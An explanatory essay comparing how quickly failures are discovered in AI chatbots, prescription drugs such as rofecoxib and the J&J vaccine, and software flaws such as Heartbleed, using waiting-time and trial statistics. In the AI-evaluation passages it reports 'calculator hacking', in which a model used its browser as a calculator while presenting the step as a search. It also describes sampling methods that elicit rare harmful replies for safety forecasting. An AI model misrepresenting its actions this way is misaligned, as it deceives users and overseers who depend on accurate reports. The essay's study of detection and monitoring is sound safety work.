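# How fast AI failures are found, compared with drug side effects and software vulnerabilities

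## What is being compared, and how a failure comes to be found

Discovery latency is the time between the release of a product with a failure and the failure becoming publicly known. If an update introduces the failure, the time starts with that update. Discovery latency is often years for prescription drugs and widely used software. For some well-known failures of chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models, it has been days or even hours. Makers of all three kinds of product test on a small scale before release and learn about the remaining failures once the public is using the product. The longer a failure takes to find, the more people it can affect before anyone can act on it.

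### The argument from mass use

Developers of language models have long held that releasing a model is a way to find its faults. In 2022 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that offering its models to outside developers had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because the misuse often differed from what it had feared most. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published a year later, repeated the point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that "we ship imperfect products, but we have a very tight feedback loop".

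OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest statement of this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger systems, watches what people do with them, and uses the lessons to make the next system safer. The statement argues that if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an April 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025), Altman said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. He also said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low.

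OpenAI's argument is that a language model's faults show quickly because hundreds of millions of people use it, and that the developer can correct them quickly, for everyone at once, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's statement gives no figure for "quickly" and only implies that having many users leads to early discovery.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, provided that developers also use it to work out when to stop. He objects to assuming continuity between models, because precautions that worked for one may fail on the next, and the lessons of the last release would then be wrong. He also thinks a developer can be bolder with a model it can still switch off. This matters for the second half of the argument, because nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make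 it up) are on other people's computers.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, challenges the first half. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes the ordinary engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, and asks what happens when people can't see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, but it keeps failing. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like, similarly removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook. His historical example is leaded petrol, whose damage became apparent only after decades of large-scale use. These are analogies, and Wentworth offers no measurements.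 But they identify the weak point, which is that having an enormous number of users doesn't help when none of them can see the fault.

### Five dates

A claim about speed needs a starting date and a finishing date, and there are at least five to choose from.

| Date | Drug | Software flaw | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure present | Sales begin | A version ships with the faulty code | A model or an update goes live |
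| First occurrence | A patient suffers the harm | Some input triggers the flaw | The model gives the bad reply |
| First recognition | A doctor or analyst suspects the drug | Someone understands the flaw | A user or employee sees a fault in the system |
| Public disclosure | A journal article or a regulator's notice | A security advisory | A post, a news story or a company statement |
| Corrective action | A warning, restriction or withdrawal | A patch | A rollback, retraining or a new filter |

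The order of these steps can vary. Software maintainers usually prepare the patch before they announce the flaw. A researcher can recognise a flaw that has not yet caused a failure in use. An AI company can notice a problem in its logs, correct it, and tell the public months later or not at all.

Published figures measure the time between different pairs of these dates. Drug studies often measure from approval to a regulator's warning or withdrawal, software studies from the faulty code change to the change that repairs it, and news stories about chatbots from launch to the first widely shared screenshot. Suppose that a chatbot update goes live on 1 March, a newspaper describes its fault on 11 March, and the company withdraws it on 1 June. The episode took ten days if measured to the newspaper report, but three months if measured to the withdrawal, as in many drug studies. Comparing years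 for drugs with days for AI may therefore mean comparing different intervals, since some of the years are time that a regulator spent deciding what to do about a harm that was already public.

### From an occurrence to a report

An occurrence has to pass through four steps to reach the public record, and it can drop out at any of them. First, it has to be detectable. A slight rise in blood pressure is harder to notice than a racist reply on a screen. Second, someone has to attribute it to the product. A heart attack in a 70-year-old man looks the same whether or not a pill contributed, and his doctor can explain it in other ways. Third, someone has to record it, in a patient's file, a bug tracker or a screenshot. Fourth, someone has to report it to a person who will publish it or act on it. A report that a doctor, patient or user chooses to send in is called a spontaneous report.

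At the recording step, a chatbot's developer can keep the whole conversation, while no pharmacy can keep a comparable record of a patient's year on a drug. But the chatbot logs are private. OpenAI concedes on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot access real conversations, so often only the laboratory that built a model has the most informative evidence about it. Users can publish individual bad exchanges, but finding a pattern across a million of them is mostly left to the company.

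The chance that an occurrence passes all four steps, q, is the product of the chances of passing each step after passing the one before. If half of all occurrences are detectable, and users blame the product for a fifth of those, keep a copy of half of the ones they blame on it, and pass on a fifth of the copies, then q = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01.

### The wait for a first report

Two more quantities complete the sum. Let n be the number of exposures a day, an exposure being one occasion on which the failure could occur (a dose, a patient-year, a conversation, a run of an AI agent), and let p be the chance of failure per exposure. On average n × p × q reports arrive each day, and the expected wait for the first is

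T = 1 / (n × p × q)

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, and q = 0.01. The failure occurs 100 times a day and produces one report a day, so T is one day. Now suppose a drug has 1,000 new patients a day, a harm affects one patient in 10,000, and doctors report 6% of cases (q = 0.06). One case occurs every ten days, so T is about 167 days.

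The chatbot's failure takes 100 million conversations, on average, to produce a report, while the drug's side effect takes only about 167,000 patients. The chatbot's failure is still reported sooner because its exposures arrive 100,000 times as fast. The central point of the argument from mass use is therefore sound.

T is an average, and individual waits vary widely. If reports arrive independently, the chance of having none by day t is e^(−t/T). For the invented drug, the first report comes within 116 days half the time and takes more than 500 days one time in twenty. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do similar arithmetic for a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Such a model gives one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about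 63%. The formula also assumes that harm follows exposure immediately. If a drug causes harm only after eighteen months, the wait is eighteen months longer, however many people take it.

Small tests before release are bad at finding rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests to five language models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely answer was counted. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats the same effect as a forecasting problem, in which risk grows with the number of queries even if the model and the kind of query stay the same.

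OpenAI now tries to narrow the gap by replaying old conversations through a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million is unlikely to appear in a replay of a million. The chance that it appears is about one in ten. In the invented chatbot's traffic, the same failure would occur ten times a day, and with q still at 1 in 100, the first report would take about ten days.

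All of this depends on q, which the mass-use argument leaves out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate measured after release was 35.2. At that rate, 100 million turns would contain about 35,000 cases. Yet a user who gets the right answer has little reason to ask which tool produced it, so q for ordinary users is probably close to zero. OpenAI got its figure by having another model grade the logs. This is a form of active surveillance, which means searching records systematically for harm instead of waiting for reports.

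Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts of AI incidents mix the same three quantities: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much AI is used, and how often its use does harm. A rising count may reflect a rise in any of them. A short wait is just as ambiguous, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous a product is.

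### When one report is not enough

If a chatbot prints a stranger's home address, one screenshot is nearly enough to prove the fault. But one heart attack in a patient taking a new painkiller is very weak evidence that the drug caused it, because people who have never taken the drug also have heart attacks, at what is called the background rate. Investigators need evidence that patients taking the drug have heart attacks more often than that.

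Suppose that 0.5% of comparable people suffer the harm each year without the product, and 1% with it. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups, users and non-users, is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

with p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of a false alarm if the product does nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. N comes to about 4,700 people per group, each followed for a year, and the verdict then rests on roughly 47 cases against 23. Smaller effects cost far more, because the difference enters as a square: to tell 0.6% from 0.5% takes about 86,000 people per group.

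If the background rate were one in a million instead, and the product still added half a percentage point, 1,000 users would have about five cases. Only a thousandth of a case would be expected without the product, so nobody would need a control group to notice the increase.

A chatbot reaches 4,700 users in moments, but the comparison also requires similar people who do not use it, and a record of what happened to both groups over a year. A developer has the conversations but seldom knows the outcomes. Mengesha and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their worked example, which concerns people who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count conversations in which the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, which can be judged from a transcript. Finding out whether the person would have come to harm anyway requires background rates and takes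 much longer.

### Discovery by use and discovery by search

The waiting-time formula assumes that every exposure has the same small chance p of triggering the failure, which is not true of many defects. A latent flaw is one that ordinary use rarely triggers, because only a few particular inputs set it off, though those inputs do so every time.

A program might fail on only one particular string of ten letters, out of about 141 trillion possible strings. If 100 million users each typed one random string a day, the expected wait for the first failure would be nearly 3,900 years, and with twice as many users it would still be more than 1,900. A programmer reading the code could find the line that checks for the string in perhaps an afternoon. The wait for a latent flaw therefore depends on how many people are looking, how good their methods are, and whether the finder tells anyone, which an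 attacker will not do. Use matters mainly indirectly, because a popular product attracts more people who look for flaws.

Search can also find random failures faster. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that evaluators can optimise for rare behaviours directly instead of waiting for them to turn up. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, and collect its answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one, and use the weighted average to estimate the original's failure rate. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

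The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to build the unsafe version, and a judge that can recognise that behaviour, so it finds more instances of failures somebody has already thought of. Wentworth gives an example of a failure nobody anticipated, in which a cheap fusion generator works exactly as its designer hoped, but nobody thought to check whether it could be used as a bomb. Williams and colleagues do look for failures they have not named beforehand, by running an automated audit over the replayed conversations. When they tried the audit in retrospect, they found it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

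## Rofecoxib and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine: five years and seven weeks

In May 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for over 18 months. By then an estimated 80 million people had used it. In February 2021 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and less than seven weeks later US health officials recommended pausing its use because of six cases of an unusual blood clot. Rofecoxib's harm was far more common than the vaccine's but took much longer to find.

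### What trials before approval miss

Most of the pivotal trials, on which the FDA bases its approvals, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*, a medical news report on drug safety research. Statisticians have a quick way to work out what such a trial can rule out, called the rule of three. If each patient has a chance p of suffering some harm, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases solves

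(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A trial with no cases among 1,000 patients is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about one in 333.

Merck had tested rofecoxib on more people than that. According to the FDA's questions and answers on Vioxx, the original safety database included about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Even for a harm with no cases among those patients, the rule of three would allow a risk as high as one in 1,667, or 48,000 people among 80 million users. The rule covers only harms so unusual that a single case would stand out. Heart attacks have a background rate, so a database of 5,000 patients can include a few caused by the drug without the total looking unusual.

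A short trial also misses harms that take time to develop, and trial patients are often healthier than the people who later take the drug. In the rofecoxib trials re-analysed in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004), the typical rate of heart attacks in the comparison groups was 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years. The rate was 11.6 among patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, and more than 40% of the rofecoxib users there had a history of cardiovascular disease. Jüni and colleagues estimated that a year of rofecoxib would cause one additional heart attack for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 in Tennessee. This estimate assumes that the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, which is hard to check because the trials included few heart patients.

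Excluding heart patients from a trial protects them from an experimental drug but makes a danger to the heart harder to detect. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, confirming the 2.24-fold risk that Jüni and colleagues eventually calculated would take about 11,400 people per group, each followed for a year, at the trial rate and about 1,400 at the Tennessee rate.

### Twenty heart attacks against four

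Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to inflammation, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 but has little effect on COX-1. Merck sponsored a large trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to test whether this made rofecoxib safer for the stomach.

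Between January and July 1999, the VIGOR researchers enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and half took naproxen, for a median of nine months. The researchers excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the previous year. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib, compared with 4.5 on naproxen, the benefit Merck had hoped for. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

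Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on rofecoxib. They also pointed out that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who were not taking aspirin even though their history of heart disease or stroke called for it. Among the other patients, the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor reading the paper could reasonably have concluded that most patients had little to worry about.

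The published figures left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, reported the omission in *Expression of Concern*. A Merck memorandum that emerged in litigation showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the three cases four and a half months before publication. With those cases included, there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, over about 2,700 patient-years in each group, so the risk was five times as high on rofecoxib. Without them, it was 4.25 times as high.

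The omission probably delayed discovery very little, since a ratio of 4.25 was already alarming and the FDA made the updated data public in 2001. But the missing cases weakened the claim that only patients who needed aspirin were in danger. Among patients who did not need it, the number of heart attacks on rofecoxib rose from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on naproxen. Curfman and colleagues called the paper's distinction between the two groups misleading.

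### The naproxen argument

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was plausible because naproxen, unlike rofecoxib, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, as aspirin does.

For naproxen alone to explain the fivefold difference in VIGOR, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1% to 25%. Merck-funded studies tended to show more protection than the others. If naproxen prevents 14% of heart attacks, VIGOR's result still implies that rofecoxib raised the risk to 5 × 0.86 = 4.3 times what it would have been with neither drug.

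Merck's side had some evidence. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of heart attack of 1.04 in the trials that compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which is practically no difference, and 2.93 in those that compared it with naproxen. They dismissed the contrast as probably due to chance, because a test for a difference between the comparisons gave p = 0.41. But the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that the test had little power to detect a difference. The confidence interval for the placebo comparison ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials were consistent with both no added risk and a doubling of the risk.

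More placebo data existed, some of it from Alzheimer's trials that Jüni and colleagues could not fully use. Researchers later pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials and counted deaths together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. In the pooled data, the excess on rofecoxib was suggestive by December 2000 (p = 0.07). It was 35% and of borderline significance by June 2001 (p = 0.05), and 39% by April 2002 (p = 0.02). Naproxen cannot explain these figures, because no patient in the comparison took it.

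Outside critics raised concerns without waiting for a placebo trial. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) reviewed the evidence on COX-2 drugs and reported that patients on rofecoxib in VIGOR had 2.38 times the rate of serious clotting events, a category that includes strokes and unstable angina as well as heart attacks. That September, according to a CBS News timeline, the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of the drug "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". The agency added the VIGOR results to the label in April 2002.

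A trial on bowel polyps settled the argument over rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk and led Merck to withdraw the drug worldwide. APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) tested whether rofecoxib would stop polyps returning in people with a history of them. Researchers gave 1,287 people 25 mg of the drug a day and 1,299 a placebo. Karha and Topol noted in a 2004 commentary that the trial excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease. Even so, 46 people on the drug had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

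### When the evidence was sufficient

Jüni and colleagues used cumulative meta-analysis to find out when the danger would have been visible to someone combining the trial results as they came in. They put 18 trials, all sponsored by Merck, in the order in which their results first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal, and recalculated the combined risk of a heart attack after each one.

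Before VIGOR, the trials had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, with no sign of a difference (p = 0.855). Adding VIGOR's 24 heart attacks lowered the p-value to 0.070. Adding the next trial, which had only 978 patients and four heart attacks, lowered it to 0.034, below the customary threshold of 0.05. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33, p = 0.010). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier.

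The pooled analysis was done in hindsight, when it was clear which outcome to examine. A safety reviewer in 2000 would have been watching many outcomes, including strokes, for which the same trials showed no difference. Anyone who recalculates the risk of a dozen outcomes after every trial will fairly often get a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Still, the fivefold difference in heart attacks in the largest trial was a good reason to watch that outcome in particular, and the pooled result became more certain as more data arrived.

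It is harder to say whether the evidence justified withdrawal in 2000. In VIGOR, patients on rofecoxib had about 0.8 fewer severe bleeds, perforations and obstructions per 100 patient-years than patients on naproxen, and about 0.6 more heart attacks. Someone with a history of ulcers and a healthy heart might have accepted that trade-off. The case for a prominent warning was much stronger, but the label did not change until 22 months after Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results.

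Other researchers have looked for the harm in ordinary medical records, with mixed results. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports the earliest trace, from a retrospective study of two Boston hospitals. Heart-attack admissions there rose to two standard deviations above the norm in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the withdrawal. But two or three months in nine years of monthly figures would be that high by chance, and nobody in January 2000 had much reason to blame a painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* reports that, in a reconstruction from European records, rofecoxib was strongly associated with heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000.

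It would have taken longer to find in British records. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* compares current users of the drug with past users, and the difference in major cardiovascular events became statistically significant only in the third year of sales. Current users' estimated risk that year was 1.46 times that of past users. The second-year estimate was almost the same, at 1.48, but it was based on fewer cases, and its confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.32 included 1, meaning no difference in risk.

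These dates make it possible to separate the delay in detecting the harm from the delay in acting on it.

| Date | What happened | Months since approval |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib | 0 |
| March 2000 | VIGOR ends | 10 |
| June 2000 | Merck sends the results to the FDA | 13 |
| November 2000 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes VIGOR | 18 |
| February 2001 | An FDA advisory committee discusses VIGOR | 21 |
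| April 2002 | The FDA adds the findings to the label | 35 |
| September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug | 64 |

The difference in heart attacks was in print after 18 months at the latest, so 46 of the 64 months came after publication. Not all 46 should count as a delay in acting, because people were still arguing in good faith about what the difference meant. A stricter count starts in June 2001, when the placebo trials taken together reached borderline significance, and still leaves 39 months before the withdrawal, about 60% of the total. For part of that time, the obstacle was that nobody had publicly combined the data. Jüni and colleagues said they could not have done their analysis without access to the FDA's files.

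### What doctors report

Trials supplied the decisive evidence against rofecoxib, which is unusual. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects. For 71% of them, the best evidence available was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials were the best evidence for only 6%. The share with case reports as the best evidence fell to 35% among drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, but that group contains only 26 drugs.

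Regulators collect spontaneous reports from doctors and patients in large databases. They usually don't know how many people took each drug, so they cannot turn the reports into a rate of harm. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular harm with that share for all other drugs. The figures below are invented.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other harms | All reports |
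|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 499,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports on drug X (20 out of 1,000) and 0.2% of the reports on other drugs (1,000 out of 500,000). The proportional reporting ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 to 15.5. A common screening rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. Drug X easily meets all three criteria, so the regulator has a safety signal to investigate.

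Suppose instead that drug X causes heart attacks, and that heart attacks make up 4% of the reports on other drugs. If the drug had no effect, 40 of its 1,000 reports would concern heart attacks. If it adds 18 more, as in the liver example, the count is 58 and the ratio is only 1.45, too low to meet the screening rule. A drug that doubles the risk of a common illness can therefore cause a great deal of harm without producing a signal.

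Uniform under-reporting does not change the ratio. If doctors send in only one case in ten, for every drug and every harm, all four counts in the table shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 10. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors report a particular harm more readily for a particular drug. Suppose newspapers link drug X to liver failure, and doctors then report three times as many of the cases they see. The 20 reports become 60 and the ratio rises to about 29, although the drug has not become more dangerous.

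Most drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the studies) from 82% to 98%. The 6% in the previous section's waiting-time example comes from this median. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was lower, at 80%, in some of the general-practice studies, but it was still 95% in several hospital studies.

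*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review, which had found that underreporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. Onakpoya and colleagues also mention forgetfulness and conflicts of interest. These factors are often irrelevant when an elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack, because the doctor does not suspect the painkiller.

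### How long it usually takes

Rofecoxib's five years were not exceptional. In the study that MDedge described, Joseph Ross and his colleagues examined all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them, or 32%, had had a safety event after approval. The researchers counted 123 events: 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, which are the most prominent kind the FDA can require, and 59 safety communications to doctors and the public. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, with an interquartile range of 2.5 to 6.0 years.

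This figure measures the time to corrective action, not to first suspicion. Rofecoxib's label change of April 2002 would not count, because it did not add a boxed warning, so the drug's first counted event might well be its withdrawal after more than five years. Doctors had been able to read about the heart attacks since its second year on the market. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* contains more direct evidence of the gap between suspicion and action. Before adding a boxed warning to one of these biologics, the FDA had usually issued a milder one.

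The median also covers only the 71 drugs that had an event. It excludes harms that were still unknown in 2017, which may take the longest to find. It is not the typical wait for a new drug either, because two-thirds of the drugs had no event during a median follow-up of almost 12 years.

In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed a newer and larger cohort, the 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, until the end of 2024. Of these, 130 (23.2%) had a safety action of the same three kinds. The researchers' main question was whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval had made a difference. When they included all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, the change in timing was not statistically significant. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to it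 fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after, but this comparison leaves out every drug whose first action came later or never.

Some of the differences within the newer group fit the idea that harms are found sooner when more people take a drug. Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to have a first action, though the confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 28. Few people take these drugs, so cases accumulate slowly. When the FDA had demanded further studies at approval, drugs had their first action in roughly a third of the time it took when it had not. The studies may have revealed harms sooner, but the FDA presumably demands them for drugs it already has doubts about, so part of the difference would exist without them.

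Figures differ for narrower groups of drugs, partly because researchers count different events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 69% had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years, but the count includes ordinary new label warnings. For drugs against rare diseases, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* gives a mean of 4.0 years to the first boxed warning or suspension. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* covers exceptionally serious side effects. Doctors first published reports of these a median of 7.5 years after approval, and in six cases the FDA strengthened its warning in the same year, so for that group most of the delay was in detecting the side effects.

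Onakpoya and colleagues measured the two delays separately. For drugs launched after 1960 that were eventually withdrawn, the median time was 4 years from launch to the first published report of the side effect, and 3 years from that report to the first withdrawal. The median from launch to withdrawal was 10 years, since medians of separate intervals need not add up to the median of the whole. First reports have come sooner for more recent drugs, but a quick first report did not lead to a correspondingly quick withdrawal.

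### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, Anne Schuchat of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Peter Marks of the FDA announced a pause in its use in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021). Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. Six recipients, all women between 18 and 48, had developed clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain and had low platelet levels. Their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

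Six cases in 6.8 million doses is about one in 1.1 million. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 3.4 million vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. No company runs trials of that size, so only mass use could have revealed the problem. The vaccination campaign gave an average of about 150,000 doses a day and reached millions of people within weeks.

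But mass use explains less of the contrast with rofecoxib than one might expect. Rofecoxib's 80 million users over 64 months average about 41,000 new users a day worldwide, so the vaccine gained recipients less than four times as fast. Rofecoxib had plenty of users, but its harm was not one that doctors could recognise.

Clots in the brain's veins are rare in young women, and clots together with low platelets are rarer still, because the body uses platelets to form clots. A calculation with an invented background rate shows how much the combination matters. Suppose that 10 people in a million get such a clot each year without the vaccine. In the two weeks after 6.8 million vaccinations, two or three cases would then be expected by coincidence, and there would be about a 5% chance of six or more, so six cases would be suggestive at best. If only one in twenty of these patients also has low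 platelets, the expected number falls to 0.13, and the chance of six or more falls below one in 100 million.

Doctors were also on the alert, because European regulators had spent the previous weeks investigating the same combination of clots and low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The emergency authorisation required vaccination providers to report serious adverse events. If doctors had reported only 6% of cases, the median reporting rate that Hazell and Shakir's review implies, six reports would have meant 100 cases. The real number was probably much closer to six, because doctors are especially likely to report a brain clot in a young woman who received a new vaccine a week earlier.

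The officials could act on so little evidence partly because a pause is easy to reverse and other vaccines were available. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. They also needed to alert doctors quickly, because the usual treatment for a blood clot is the anticoagulant heparin, which Schuchat and Marks warned could be dangerous for these patients. If the officials had waited for statistical certainty, doctors might have harmed the next patient by giving her heparin.

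If the vaccine had caused six extra heart attacks instead of clots, probably nobody would have noticed. At the low rate in the rofecoxib trials, 6.8 million people have about 380 heart attacks in any two weeks, and that number varies by about 20 either way by chance. Based on the cases known in April 2021, a year on rofecoxib caused roughly 2,000 times as many heart attacks per person as a dose of the vaccine caused clots. If rofecoxib had caused that rare clotting disorder as often as it caused heart attacks, four or five of the 5,000 patients tested before approval would have developed it, assuming each had taken the drug for six months. Merck's researchers would very likely have noticed before the drug went on sale.

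## Heartbleed and how long software vulnerabilities stay hidden

Rofecoxib was harming patients long before anyone could prove it, and much of the delay came from failing to connect the harm with the drug. A security flaw may cause no noticeable harm until someone finds it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was introduced to users in a new version released in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014, 754 days later. Nobody is known to have found it during the first 737 of those days.

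### A message with the wrong length

Web servers and many other programs use OpenSSL to encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with "https". TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there by sending a short message, which the other end sends back. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a heartbeat request consists of a type, a two-byte number giving the length of the message, the message itself and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

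OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the length of the message it received. Suppose an attacker sent a one-byte message and gave its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The server would copy that byte and the data next to it in memory, up to the stated length, and send everything back. That data could include other people's passwords or the secret key the server uses to prove its identity. An attacker could repeat the request until something useful turned up. The fix added a check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds the length of its message.

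The Finnish security company Codenomicon, one of Heartbleed's two known discoverers, tried the attack on its own servers. Its account, *The Heartbleed Bug*, reports that its engineers extracted secret keys, user names, passwords and emails without privileged access.

### Settling the dates

*The Human Side of Heartbleed*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014), says that a German graduate student working on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer made the mistake that caused Heartbleed in 2011, and that a British consultant approved the change.

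| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2011 | The faulty code enters OpenSSL | −74 |
| 14 March 2012 | OpenSSL 1.0.1 is released with the flaw | 0 |
| 21 March 2014 | Google patches its own servers | 737 |
| 1 April 2014 | Google tells the OpenSSL team | 748 |
| 3 April 2014 (Finnish time) | Codenomicon finds the flaw independently | 750 |
| 7 April 2014 | OpenSSL publishes the flaw and the fix | 754 |

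Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw first. Durumeric and colleagues date the discovery to 21 March, while a newspaper investigation, summarised by bennyboy64 in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* on the technology site Slashdot, dates it "on or before" that day. "On or before" is safer, because Google was already patching its servers on the 21st and must have known about the flaw by then.

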